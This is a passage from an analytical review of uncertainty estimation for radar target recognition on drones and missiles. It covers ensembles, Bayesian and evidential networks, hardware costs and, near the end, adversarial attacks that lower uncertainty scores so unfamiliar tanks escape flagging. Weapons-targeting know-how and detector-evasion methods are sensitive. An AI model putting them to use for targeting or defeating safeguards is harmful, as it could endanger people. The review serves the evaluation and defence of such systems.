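The confuser vehicles used in training may also account for much of the performance. Flynn and colleagues report no ensemble trained without them, so their results don't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of learning to reject these three vehicles. A developer can copy the approach by collecting images of civilian lorries and obsolete tanks, but how well it works on a new vehicle depends on whether that vehicle resembles the training confusers more than the targets.

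Flynn and colleagues found that many of the remaining missed confusers received one of two target names. They identify the classes by number, so it is unclear whether these confusers closely resembled the targets they were mistaken for. Averaging 25 networks can evidently still leave a consistent confusion between particular vehicles undetected. The experiment also used only one division of the vehicles into targets and confusers. Given how much Lee and Kim's result changed when they swapped the groups, another division might have produced a noticeably different AUROC.

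The team set the threshold at the point on the ROC curve where the share of confusers caught most exceeded the share of targets wrongly flagged. They apparently chose it using the test images, which may have inflated the results. Even so, accuracy with confusers included was only 74.0 percent.

### The Pretoria Bayesian network

At the University of Pretoria, Blomerus (2021), in *Improved explainability through uncertainty estimation in automatic target recognition of SAR images*, tested a different kind of Bayesian network on MSTAR. Each weight has a bell curve instead of a single value, and training adjusts the centre and width of every curve. The network draws new weights for each pass. The epistemic uncertainty for a class is the variance of its probability over T passes:

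(1/T) Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)²

If three passes give the T-72 probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the mean p̄ is 0.7 and the variance is 0.02.

The Bayesian network was 93.1 percent accurate, compared with 96.8 percent for a similar ordinary network. That is 69 errors per thousand images instead of 32, though Blomerus calls the accuracy marginally lower. But Blomerus reports that the Bayesian network could indicate low confidence on OOD images, while the ordinary network was overconfident.

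The evidence for that advantage is very limited. *Feedback-Assisted Automatic Target and Clutter Discrimination Using a Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network* (2022), the journal article that followed, illustrates it with two MSTAR images, one familiar and one OOD. On the OOD image, the ordinary network assigned a probability of 100 percent to a wrong class. The Bayesian network spread its probability more widely, and its average epistemic uncertainty was significantly higher than on the familiar image. The article concludes that the network can deal with OOD samples by refusing to classify them, but it reports no AUROC or rejection rate, so it does not show how often uncertainty rises on OOD images.

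In the article's second experiment, the network searched for vehicles in four large scenes from a NATO working group, which a different radar had recorded over different terrain. The network had only two classes, target and clutter, and examined each scene through a small sliding window. The researchers coloured each scene by epistemic uncertainty, which was highest over the targets but also high over buildings, dense trees and deep shadows.

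An operator who set aside every uncertain window would therefore lose many of the targets. The article attributes the high values to the predicted class always having the highest uncertainty. That can't be the cause with only two classes, because their probabilities sum to one and so have identical variances. The cause may instead lie in the training data. The target examples came from MSTAR and the clutter examples from the NATO scenes, so the network could partly tell them apart by which radar had made the image. A vehicle in a NATO scene would then have the shape of a target but the texture of clutter, which could make the network uncertain.

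The article mainly proposes retraining the network on windows that it got wrong with low uncertainty. An uncertainty threshold misses these mistakes, so someone who already knows the right answers has to find them. The abstract attributes an 11.8 percent improvement in recall, the share of targets found, and a 7.08 percent reduction in the false positive rate to the extra training, but the discussion section swaps the two figures. The gain came from new labelled examples, so it is little evidence of how well the method handles unfamiliar vehicles that nobody has labelled.

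Other radar researchers have used Bayesian methods to estimate uncertainty in detections. *Explainable, Physics Aware, Trustworthy AI Paradigm Shift for Synthetic Aperture Radar* describes a ship detector with MC dropout, in which two large ships had relatively uncertain outlines. *Uncertainty Exploration* (2023) covers parts of a radar image in turn to find which reflections make a Bayesian detector uncertain. Both methods could help an analyst decide whether to trust a detection, but measuring uncertainty about a ship's outline differs from recognising that its class is missing from the list of known classes.

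### Detectors built for radar

Several alternatives look for unusual features instead of disagreement between networks. Flynn and colleagues cite work by Hill that used Gaussian mixture models to detect OOD images in SAMPLE+. Such a model describes the features of familiar images as a sum of bell curves:

p(z) = Σᵢ wᵢ N(z; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

Here z is an image's list of features, and each curve has a weight wᵢ, centre μᵢ and spread Σᵢ. The detector flags images with a low density p(z).

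Using several bell curves suits radar because a vehicle can look quite different from the front and from the side. Suppose one feature of the T-72 is near −3 from the front and +3 from the side, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each case, and a T-62 has a value of 0. A single bell curve fitted to all the T-72 images would be centred on 0, so the T-62 would look like the most typical T-72. With two curves, the density at 0 is about 30 million times lower than at either centre, so the T-62 can be flagged as unfamiliar. The mixture model would still miss a T-62 whose features fell near −3 or +3.

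Lee and Kim instead compare a new image with the training images of each class. They rescale each list of features to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then subtract one list from the other. The variance of the difference is

σ² = 2(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the two lists. It is 0.4 for a correlation of 0.8 and 2 for no correlation. In their example, an image of a listed howitzer had a variance below 1 against other howitzer images and above 1 against the four other known classes. An unknown vehicle should be above 1 against all five. The subtraction can also cancel clutter that both images share, which is useful if they come from similar scenes. Lee and Kim applied the idea to five existing detectors. They mention MC dropout and deep ensembles, but neither was among the five.

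This method would also miss a T-62 whose features correlate strongly with a T-72's. Training on outliers addresses that problem more directly, because it can change the features themselves. In *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*, Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021) added a large and varied set of unlabelled images from outside the listed classes. They altered these images adversarially and trained the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes even on the altered images. Hein and colleagues used a similar method with noise, which did little for objects that resembled the training images. Real radar outliers could teach the network more about the differences between vehicles.

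Inkawhich and colleagues report that their method nearly doubled OOD detection performance over the baseline in key settings on SAMPLE. It did especially well with only synthetic training data, where Flynn and colleagues' ensemble did worse than a single network. This makes the choice of outliers look more promising than extra networks when no measured radar images of a vehicle exist, but the two experiments are not directly comparable. "Nearly doubled" also leaves the absolute performance unclear, since it could mean a rise from 45 to 85 percent or from 10 to 19 percent.

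Other designs build the rejection of unknown vehicles into the classifier. In *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) train the network to reserve a bounded region of its feature space for possible unknown classes, and use information about the points on a vehicle that scatter radar waves. They report better results on public data than mainstream methods. *Extended Openmax approach for the classification of radar images* (2023) adapts Bendale and Boult's method to radar.

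In *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio have the recogniser report a set of possible names, with a chosen error rate for leaving out the true one. An operator might see "T-72 or BTR-70" instead of one doubtful name. A T-62 is not among the listed names, so the sets help with unfamiliar vehicles only if "unknown" is a possible answer. The method also needs some measured images to set the confidence levels.

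### The 2023 radar-optical challenge

Competitions are a useful check because many teams face the same hidden test. *Multi-modal Aerial View Object Classification Challenge Results* (Low, Nina and colleagues, 2023) describes one that used images of civilian traffic from a flight over Dayton, Ohio. One track used radar images alone, and the other used pairs of radar and optical images.

The teams had to recognize ten classes, including sedans, vans and buses. The test contained 2,000 images from these classes and 3,745 from classes absent from the training set. Sedans with trailers (872 images) and SUVs with trailers (681) made up 41 percent of the unfamiliar images. Both were close to the ten classes, which included sedans and SUVs as well as two kinds of truck with trailers. The other unfamiliar images showed people on foot, aircraft and other objects.

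The most accurate teams were not the best at detecting unfamiliar objects:

| Team | Test images | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| fcai21 (winner) | Radar | 63.2% | 0.71 |
| qingqing (third) | Radar | 53.2% | 0.85 |
| overfittinghhh (winner) | Radar and optical | 89.6% | 0.68 |
| doggie (third) | Radar and optical | 69.8% | 0.85 |

Adding optical images raised the best accuracy a lot, but the best AUROC among the top ten teams was 0.85 on both tracks. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar objects follow bell curves of equal width, and 5 percent of familiar objects are wrongly flagged, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 catches about 9 of 20 unfamiliar objects, and one with 0.68 catches about 3. The sixth-place team on the radar track had an AUROC of 0.44, which is worse than chance.

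The scoring rule encouraged this imbalance. Accuracy made up three quarters of the score and AUROC one quarter, so raising accuracy by one percentage point helped a team as much as raising AUROC by 0.03. An army that chooses a recogniser based on accuracy alone gives its supplier even less reason to work on unfamiliar targets.

Some of the detection results are probably also too optimistic, because the top two teams on the radar track used test images for training. The second-placed team, with an AUROC of 0.80, gave the test images provisional labels and then trained a separate network to distinguish the ones labeled familiar from the ones labeled unfamiliar. The winner added the test images it was most confident about to its training set. A team can do this after collecting thousands of images from the area where it will operate, but a drone would not have those images when it first encountered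 a T-62.

### Evidential networks in radar

Researchers have used evidential networks with radar mainly for purposes other than rejecting confuser vehicles. *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* (2019) uses a Dirichlet network to map which parts of a scene are free and which are occupied. The network assigns its uncertainty to a third category, "unknown", for places it can't classify as either. A good map of this kind should mark the place where a T-62 stands as occupied with low uncertainty, so it would not warn that the vehicle is unfamiliar.

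*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation SAR Target Recognition Based on Evidential Deep Learning* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) adapts a recogniser from labelled simulated images to unlabelled real ones. The recogniser predicts labels for the real images, and evidential uncertainty helps decide which labels are reliable enough to use in training. The paper reports excellent recognition performance.

*Cross-Resolution SAR Target Detection Using Structural Hierarchy Adaptation and Reliable Adjacency Alignment* (Qin, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses vacuity in a similar way when a radar's resolution changes. The same vehicle shows more bright points at higher resolution, so a detector trained on coarse images does poorly on fine ones. The network uses uncertainty to avoid matching new images to unreliable examples. Qin, Zou and colleagues describe this use of evidential learning as largely unexplored.

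Both methods need uncertainty to separate correct from incorrect classifications of known target types, but neither needs it to rise for new types. An unfamiliar vehicle could even do harm. If the unlabelled images include a T-62 that the network confidently classifies as a T-72, the adaptation may accept that label and train on it. The network would then become more confident in its mistake.

A short search of arXiv and the web found no published test of an evidential network on held-out confusers in radar images, though it could have missed one. The existing MSTAR data would be enough for such a test. A developer could leave each of the ten vehicles out of training in turn, set a vacuity threshold using images of the other nine, and record how often images of the omitted vehicle exceed it. Leaving out the T-62 would show how often the network mistakes that tank for a T-72 without flagging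 it.

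## Computing cost on drones, missiles and other small platforms

A recogniser on a ground station can use as many networks as its owner will pay for, but on a small drone or missile the processor has to fit in the airframe, get rid of its own heat and share a battery with the radio and sensors. Engineers call these limits size, weight and power, or SWaP. They limit the memory available for a neural network's weights, the energy it can use per image and how long it can take to give an answer.

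An evidential network needs only one pass per image, which is the main practical argument for it. *ELLIPSE* (2026), a robotics paper, calls the delay from dropout and ensembles prohibitive for real-time robots. In *Evidential Deep Learning for Uncertainty Quantification and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Jet Identification* (2025), which used particle-physics data, dropout and ensembles both took ten times as long as evidential networks.

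### A budget for a ResNet-18

The 25-network radar ensemble for rejecting confusers used ResNet-18, which in its standard form has about 11.7 million weights. At 32 bits (four bytes) each, the weights take up about 47 MB per network. The timings below assume an illustrative 10 milliseconds per pass, with passes run one after another.

| Method | Memory for weights | Delay per image | Images per second |
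|---|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary or evidential | 47 MB | 10 ms | 100 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 234 MB | 50 ms | 20 |
| Ensemble of 25 | 1.17 GB | 250 ms | 4 |
| 30 dropout passes | 47 MB | 300 ms | about 3 |

The delay grows if the detection stage finds several possible targets in one frame. Classifying 20 patches takes 0.2 seconds with one network, 1 second with an ensemble of five and 6 seconds with 30 dropout passes per patch. A missile flying at 300 metres per second would travel 60 metres, 300 metres and 1.8 kilometres in those times.

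If the processor draws 10 watts while computing, one 10-millisecond pass uses 0.1 joules and 30 passes use 3 joules. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 would cut the five-network ensemble to 59 MB, still five times the memory of a single network stored the same way.

Dropout saves memory, but *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* notes that it often needs more samples, each requiring a pass through the network, than more sophisticated methods to reach comparable uncertainty quality. In *Visual Analysis of Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks for Deep Image Synthesis* (2024), which tested networks that generate images, a dropout network took up 72 MB and a 20-member ensemble 1,440 MB, but 100 dropout passes took 0.077 seconds per image and the ensemble took 0.032. Training took 18 hours for the dropout network and 235 for the ensemble.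 Training runs on computers on the ground, but it must be repeated whenever an army adds to the vehicles the network must recognize.

A processor with idle capacity can shorten the delay by running passes in parallel. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* (2025) suggests copying the input N times and processing the copies as one batch, with different units switched off for each. The processor still does the arithmetic for every copy, so this saves much less energy than time.

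### Measurements on small processors

Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*, measured these costs on an NXP MCXN947, a microcontroller with an Arm Cortex-M33 processor and a small neural accelerator. Their network, a one-dimensional ResNet, looks for heart disease in ten-second electrical recordings. For its full-width version, their figures work out as follows per recording:

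| | Processor alone | With the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 2.0 s, 18 mJ | 0.1 s, 1.5 mJ |
| Ensemble of 10 | 20.5 s, 184 mJ | 1.0 s, 15 mJ |
| 30 dropout passes | 61 s, 551 mJ | 3.0 s, 44 mJ |

They measured single passes and multiplied by the number of passes, so the rows differ by exactly that factor. On the processor alone, neither the ensemble nor dropout could finish one recording before the next arrived. The accelerator was fast enough for heart recordings, but 3 seconds per input would still be far too slow for a drone's video. The figures exclude the sensor, the radio and the final calculation of the uncertainty score. Ibrahim and Meijer work for NXP, which makes the chip.

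Each pass takes more computation on radar data, because a radar echo has a strength and a phase, recorded together as a complex number, and multiplying two complex numbers takes four ordinary multiplications. In *Algorithm and Hardware Co-Design for Efficient Complex-Valued Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended MC dropout to networks that work on such numbers. They ran it on a Xilinx Kintex XCKU115, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is a chip whose circuits can be configured for one task. The chip ran one model about 4.5 times as fast as a graphics processor and another 13 times as fast, with less than a tenth of the power. Even the smaller speed-up implies that each image took only about 2 percent of the energy. Their data included SAR patches, so repeated passes on a radar platform look more practical than the ResNet-18 budget suggests, at least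 for small networks and an army willing to design custom hardware.

Hardware that uses less energy can be slower. *Hardware-Aware Neural Dropout Search for Reliable Uncertainty Prediction on FPGA* (2024) reports a dropout design for handwritten digits that drew 60.5 times less power than a graphics processor and was 33 times as energy efficient. If efficiency here means energy per image, the FPGA took almost twice as long. *Adaptive AI* (2026) shows the same trade-off between two ordinary microcontrollers running ResNet-8, a small network, on a 32-by-32-pixel colour image. An Arm Cortex-M7 took 60 milliseconds and used 17.2 mJ, while a Cortex-M4 took 298 milliseconds and used 8.9 mJ. Thirty passes through the network would take about 1.8 seconds on the M7 and 9 seconds on the M4.

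On the smallest devices, an ensemble may not fit in memory. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *SNAP-UQ*, ran tests on two microcontrollers, the smaller of which had less than a megabyte of storage. A compact CIFAR-10 network took up 180 KB on the smaller device, but a deep ensemble did not fit. On the larger device, the ensemble took up 680 KB and the single network 280 KB.

Their timings are harder to interpret. On the larger device, the ensemble took 125 milliseconds and a single network took 95, a surprisingly small difference if the ensemble ran several full networks in sequence. Their own method ran faster than the plain network even though it adds calculations, apparently in part because they compiled the two differently.

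### What else needs only one pass

Evidential networks need less computation than dropout or ensembles, but not less than other scores that need a single pass. The top softmax probability takes one pass and requires no special training. The same is true of the energy score, which Shen and colleagues consider the best way to understand what an evidential network computes. In Ray's comparison, the top probability was slightly better than vacuity at flagging both house numbers and unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes. A buyer whose platform can run only one pass should therefore compare an evidential network with the top probability first.

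Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025) argue in *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* that an evidential network cannot correct a confident mistake because it processes each input in a single pass. They propose making several slightly altered copies of the image, running the same network on each, and reducing the total evidence when the outputs conflict. They report that this cut the share of out-of-distribution inputs the system accepted by up to about 55 percent.

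Barker and colleagues describe the overhead as low, and the method needs no retraining or extra weights. But it needs a pass for every copy, so with five copies the evidential ResNet-18 in the budget would drop from 100 images a second to 20, the same as an ensemble of five.

### Repeating only part of the network

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists efficient ensembles and last-layer or single-pass approaches as separate families of methods. Most of these methods save computation by sharing work between the versions of the model.

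The simplest way to share computation between repetitions is to apply dropout only in the last layers. The processor runs the earlier layers once, stores their output and repeats only the last layers. If the last layers take 0.5 of the 10 milliseconds needed for a full pass, 30 repetitions take 24.5 milliseconds in total instead of 300. But every repetition then uses the same image features, so the repetitions cannot undo a feature collapse in the earlier layers.

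An early-exit ensemble attaches small classifiers at several depths of one network and compares their predictions. In *High Frequency EEG Artifact Detection with Uncertainty via Early Exit Paradigm* (2021), five dropout passes multiplied the delay by 5.2, while an early-exit ensemble multiplied it by 1.1. The classifiers' predictions can differ somewhat because they use features from different depths, but they all depend on the same early layers.

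A cascade runs one network on every image and runs the rest of the ensemble only if the first network's score is close to the alarm threshold, as in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (2023). If a tenth of images go on to four more networks, the average is 1.4 passes per image. The memory requirement and the longest delay are still those of five networks. More seriously, if the first network classifies a T-62 as a T-72 with high confidence, the other four never process the image, though they might have classified it differently.

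### BatchEnsemble: an ensemble or a single model?

BatchEnsemble shares one set of weights among all its members and gives each member a few numbers of its own. For a layer with weight matrix W, member i uses

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

Here rᵢ and sᵢ are short lists of numbers that belong to that member, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. Each member multiplies every shared weight by one number for its row and another for its column. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds only 1,024 numbers.

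The method saves far more memory than computation. Its members can run in one batch, which is fast on a graphics processor with spare capacity, but each member still processes its own copy of the image. On a processor without spare capacity, four members would take nearly as long as four separate networks.

Two studies from January 2026 reached opposite conclusions about how well it works. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers, using the top probability of the averaged prediction as the score. Their dropout network ran four passes, and both ensembles had four members:

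| Method | Weights (millions) | AUROC | House numbers accepted | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 11.17 | 0.893 | 31.8% | – |
| MC dropout | 11.17 | 0.884 | 32.4% | 0.122 |
| BatchEnsemble | 11.22 | 0.888 | 29.7% | 0.010 |
| Deep ensemble | 44.71 | 0.924 | 19.9% | 0.277 |

The fourth column gives the miss rate when the threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar images. Only the deep ensemble clearly improved on a single network. Dropout did no better than a single network here, although it needed four times as many passes. BatchEnsemble's members made nearly the same predictions even on images of house numbers, so its mutual information would be a poor way to flag unfamiliar images.

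Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight settings available to a deep ensemble. That is true of almost any method that shares weights, so it does not show that the members must agree. Their smaller experiment with a simple three-layer network trained on digits is more persuasive. The BatchEnsemble members had nearly identical weights and made nearly identical predictions, even for pictures of clothing.

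*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on tables of data, such as census records and house prices, and on time series, such as daily temperatures. With ten members, BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles overall and clearly beat dropout. On some of the tables, a single network did equally well, so matching a deep ensemble there is weak evidence that BatchEnsemble works like one. The California house prices are better evidence, because BatchEnsemble did not behave like a single network on them. When the test included extreme values missing from the training data, the typical error was about 0.18 for BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble, and 0.54 for dropout and the single network.

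Blørstad and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from using convolutional networks, which reuse the same small set of weights across the whole image. This reuse may make it harder for ensemble members to diverge. They concede that this does not explain the result on digits, where the network had no convolutions.

Network size may also matter. Each member's own parameters equaled 6 to 16 percent of a single network's weights in the table and time-series networks, compared with about 2 percent in the digit network and 0.1 percent in ResNet-18. Members of the larger networks therefore had much less freedom to differ. But the original BatchEnsemble paper reported better results with larger image networks trained for longer, which this explanation would not predict. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of that success to the larger networks, not to the ensemble.

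The studies also differed in that Zamyatin and colleagues included images of new classes, whereas Blørstad and colleagues tested accuracy, calibration and the ranking of errors without new classes. Even on the house prices, the variance due to disagreement rose from 0.001 to 0.386 for the deep ensemble but only to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble. A military developer with a large image network should expect results closer to those of Zamyatin and colleagues until a test on held-out vehicles shows otherwise.

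Other designs share weights differently. Tiny Deep Ensemble, which Lamaakal and colleagues describe, duplicates only the normalisation layers. Masksembles replaces dropout's random selections with a fixed set. In the 2024 FPGA study, a ResNet with Masksembles had the same 15.4-millisecond delay as one with ordinary dropout, and its calibration error was 3.6 percent instead of 7.4. However, its average predictive entropy was 0.63 instead of 0.99, and the study treats higher entropy as better. A developer who chose between the two by calibration error might therefore get a network that is worse at flagging unfamiliar targets.

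### Distilling an ensemble

Distillation trains one network to imitate an ensemble, so the platform has to run only that network. In the ResNet-18 budget, it would cut the size of a 25-network ensemble from 1.17 GB to about 47 MB and the running time from 250 milliseconds to about 10. The developer still has to train all 25 networks first.

A network trained to reproduce only the ensemble's average prediction loses the information about how much the members disagree. Bootstrap distillation preserves this information, but the network learns it only from the training images, which include no T-62s.

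In Lamaakal and colleagues' tests, a distilled ensemble called HYDRA had an AUROC of 0.90 for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. The deep ensemble scored 0.92 and the single network 0.88, so distillation kept about half of the ensemble's small gain. These figures need some caution, because for speech recordings the same table lists identical scores for all seven rival methods on two tests.

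### Measuring distance before classifying

Distance-aware models also need only one pass, but they use extra memory that depends on what they store about the training data. A nearest-neighbour detector that kept 512 features for each of the 2,747 MSTAR training images would need about 5.6 MB. Lamaakal and colleagues object that many single-pass methods require changes to the network, unfamiliar training examples or additional layers too large for a microcontroller.

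Ibrahim and colleagues put a separate distance filter in front of the classifier. The filter, Deep SVDD, learns to map familiar recordings close to a fixed point and uses the squared distance from that point as its score. If it rejects a recording, the classifier never runs. The average energy per recording is

E = E_f + (1 − r) E_c

where E_f is the cost of the filter, E_c the cost of one classifier pass and r the share of recordings that the filter rejects. Dropout with K passes costs K × E_c even for the recordings it rejects. With a narrower classifier on the processor alone, the filter and classifier together used between 1.9 and 7.0 mJ per recording. Ensembles of five or ten used 8.8 to 17.5 mJ, and 30 dropout passes used 52.5 mJ. One pass without any uncertainty score used about 1.8 mJ. They did not test an evidential network, which would have been the filter's most obvious competitor.

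To test detection, they left one type of heart disease out of training at a time, much as a radar researcher might leave out the T-62. These are each method's best AUROC values, chosen after seeing the test results:

| Disease left out | Distance filter | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | 0.779 | 0.694 | 0.691 |
| Conduction disturbance | 0.766 | 0.683 | 0.685 |
| ST/T change | 0.665 | 0.740 | 0.732 |
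| Myocardial infarction | 0.673 | 0.706 | 0.692 |

The filter was better for two diseases and worse for the other two, so a developer could not have picked the best method without knowing which disease would be missing. None of the methods detected unfamiliar recordings well. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of familiar recordings would catch about 6 of 20 unfamiliar ones at the highest AUROC in the table and 3 of 20 at the lowest.

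## Attacks that lower the uncertainty score

In the tests of unfamiliar targets described so far, nobody had disguised the heart recordings, ships or vehicles. But if an army relies on an uncertainty score to flag unfamiliar vehicles, the enemy has a reason to keep that score low.

Most research on deliberate attacks covers attacks on the label, in which the attacker slightly changes the pixels of a correctly classified image until the network misclassifies it. An attack on the uncertainty score lowers the score, whatever label the network gives. A recogniser whose classes don't include the T-62 will mislabel it even without an attack, so the enemy only has to keep the score too low for the tank to be flagged.

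### Why resisting one attack says little about the other

Suppose the three-vehicle recogniser raises an alarm when predictive entropy exceeds 0.5. These invented logits show the difference between the two attacks:

| Image | Logits (T-72, BTR-70, ZIL-131) | Reported name | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-72, unaltered | 4, 1, 0 | T-72 | 0.27 |
| T-72, altered to change its name | 2, 2.2, 0 | BTR-70 | 0.87 |
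| T-62, unaltered | 1.5, 1, 0 | T-72 | 0.95 |
| T-62, altered to look certain | 5, 1, 0 | T-72 | 0.13 |

The attack on the T-72 changes the predicted class but leaves the image near the boundary between two classes, where entropy is high, so the system still flags it. A tester who tried only this attack would conclude that the score protects the system. The attack on the T-62 pushes the image further into the class the model had already predicted, without needing to cross a boundary, and the system no longer flags it.

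Ledda, Angioni and colleagues observed this pattern in real networks in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023). When they pushed an image towards a wrong class, uncertainty rose while the prediction was changing, then fell as the network favoured the wrong class more strongly. Uncertainty is therefore still high when the network first misclassifies the image, but continuing the attack can lower it.

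The early evidential papers tested only attacks designed to change the predicted class. In the 2018 tests by Sensoy and colleagues, a single pixel shift of this kind left EDL with high entropy on its mistakes. *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (2018) took such results to mean that EDL is more robust to adversarial attacks because it generates less evidence for the altered images. But nobody had altered those images to increase the evidence. In their 2024 paper on risk-aware classification, Sensoy and colleagues claimed only that EDL was robust to "traditional" attacks and left stronger defences to future work.

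As Ledda and colleagues recount, Feinman and co-authors proposed in 2017 to detect altered images by the variance across dropout passes. On CIFAR-10, their detector caught 96 percent of altered images while wrongly rejecting 1 percent of ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack that changed the label and also lowered the variance, and it evaded the detector 98 percent of the time. The attack needed unusually large changes to the image, so the detector did make attacks harder. In 2018, Grosse and co-authors described an attack that aimed for more than 95 percent confidence in a wrong class, with uncertainty no higher than for the original image.

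### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Ledda and colleagues express the attacker's goal as

minimise U(x + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where U is the uncertainty score, x the image, δ the change and ε a limit on its size. The formula doesn't mention the correct label. Published tests often set ε at 8/255, which lets each pixel move by about 3 percent of its range.

An attacker might also want to raise the score. If the attacker pushed another 300 of the 980 known vehicles in the surveillance example over the threshold, the operator would get 359 flags instead of 59 and might start ignoring them. Ledda and colleagues describe this attack but test only the one that lowers the score.

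An attack's success depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights, perhaps from a captured drone, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. An attacker without the weights can develop the change to the image on a substitute network and hope that it also works on the real one. Some defences add steps around the network, such as comparing several altered copies of each image, and an attacker who has the weights may not know about these steps. An adaptive attack takes the whole defence into account. If a defence has been tested only against other attacks, it may have worked only because the attacker did not know about it.

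A digital attack edits the image after the sensor has recorded it, so the attacker needs access to the data. A physical attack changes the vehicle or its surroundings, and the change must work at varying distances, angles and light levels. But camouflage doesn't have to be invisible, so a limit of 3 percent per pixel is a poor guide to what a physical attacker can do.

The consequences also depend on the object. Lowering the score of a correctly named T-72 does little direct harm. Lowering it for a misnamed T-72 hides a mistake that the operator might have caught, and lowering it for a T-62 hides the fact that the system can't name that vehicle.

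### Making unfamiliar images look certain

In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) attacked images of unfamiliar objects with white-box methods that raised a network's confidence in the class it already favoured. The networks rejected any image they classified with less than 90 percent confidence.

The methods were deep ensembles, ensembles with adversarial training, and three single-pass models. DUQ, one of the single-pass models, measures the distance from an image's features to a central point for each class. The other two, DUE and SNGP, put a Gaussian process on top of the learned features. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the share of house numbers rejected was:

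| Method | Unaltered | ε = 0.016 | ε = 0.031 | ε = 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 53% | 39% | 59% | 76% |
| Ensemble, trained on small changes | 93% | 65% | 48% | 42% |
| Ensemble, trained on larger changes | 98% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| DUQ | 100% | 72% | 13% | 4% |
| DUE | 95% | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| SNGP | 90% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

Changing pixels by less than 2 percent of their range cut SNGP's rejection rate for unfamiliar images from 90 percent to almost zero. DUE looks much more resistant in this test, but when Zeng and colleagues trained it on digits and attacked letters, its rejection rate fell from 69 percent to 1 percent. A method's resistance on one pair of image collections is therefore weak evidence of its resistance on another.

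Zeng and colleagues also show two attacked images of house numbers, picked at random. An adversarially trained ensemble classified a 6 as a dog, and DUE classified a 4 as an aeroplane, both with more than 90 percent confidence. DUE's confidence was only about 50 percent before the attack. These examples show that such failures happen, but the table gives a better idea of how often.

The ensemble figures are optimistic because the ensembles faced a weaker attack than the single-pass models. Zeng and colleagues attacked the ensembles with one large step and the other models with many small steps. They considered this fairer because the adversarially trained ensembles had learned from single-step changes. A single large step can overshoot, which probably explains why the plain ensemble rejected more images as the permitted change grew, even though an attacker allowed larger changes could still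 have made the smaller one. (For the smallest change, one of the paper's tables gives 39 percent for this ensemble and another gives 43.)

Adversarial training raised the share of unaltered house-number images rejected from 53 to 98 percent, but part of that rise could come from the network being less confident about all images. The study doesn't report how many ordinary CIFAR-10 images each method rejected at the same threshold.

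### Five fixed networks against random dropout

Ledda and colleagues used stronger attacks on ensembles and got a less favourable result. They compared MC dropout, ensembles of five networks and DUQ, using networks trained on CIFAR-10. One of their attacks reduced the variance between predictions, and another pushed all the predictions towards the class that was already most likely.

On familiar images, the trained dropout networks and the ensemble had similar uncertainty before the attacks. At the largest permitted change, the attacks cut the ensemble's variance to about 10⁻⁶ and the dropout networks' to about 10⁻⁴. Accuracy did not fall, so someone monitoring only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

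They then mixed 600 familiar images with 900 unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-100 and attacked the unfamiliar ones. Without an attack, all the methods tended to reject unfamiliar images first. As the attack was allowed to change the images more, the methods eventually began rejecting familiar images first. In the tank example, the operator would check real T-72s while altered T-62s went through. Ledda and colleagues concluded that deep ensembles were the least robust method they tested and that dropout tended to be the most robust, which surprised them because ensembles have a good reputation.

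A likely explanation is that an attack on an ensemble only has to work against five fixed networks, whereas dropout makes a new random selection of units on every pass. A change that works on one selection may not work on the next, so the attacker has to find one that works on average. Ledda and colleagues suggest that a larger ensemble might be harder to attack but would need more computing power, though they didn't test one.

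Dropout's lead is too small to make it a defence. At a variance of 10⁻⁴, probabilities differ between passes by about one percentage point, which would look like certainty to most operators. The lead also seems to depend on using dropout during training. At the largest change to the input, one attack completely defeated the other techniques, apparently including networks that had dropout added after training. Ledda and colleagues call their classification results preliminary. They also tested no evidential networks or adversarially trained ensembles, so their ranking covers only some of a buyer's options.

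DUQ was easier to attack because it makes a single prediction without random variation. Moving an image towards the nearest class centre makes the network more certain. Even small changes damaged DUQ's ability to pick out unfamiliar images, consistent with its steep decline in Zeng and colleagues' tests.

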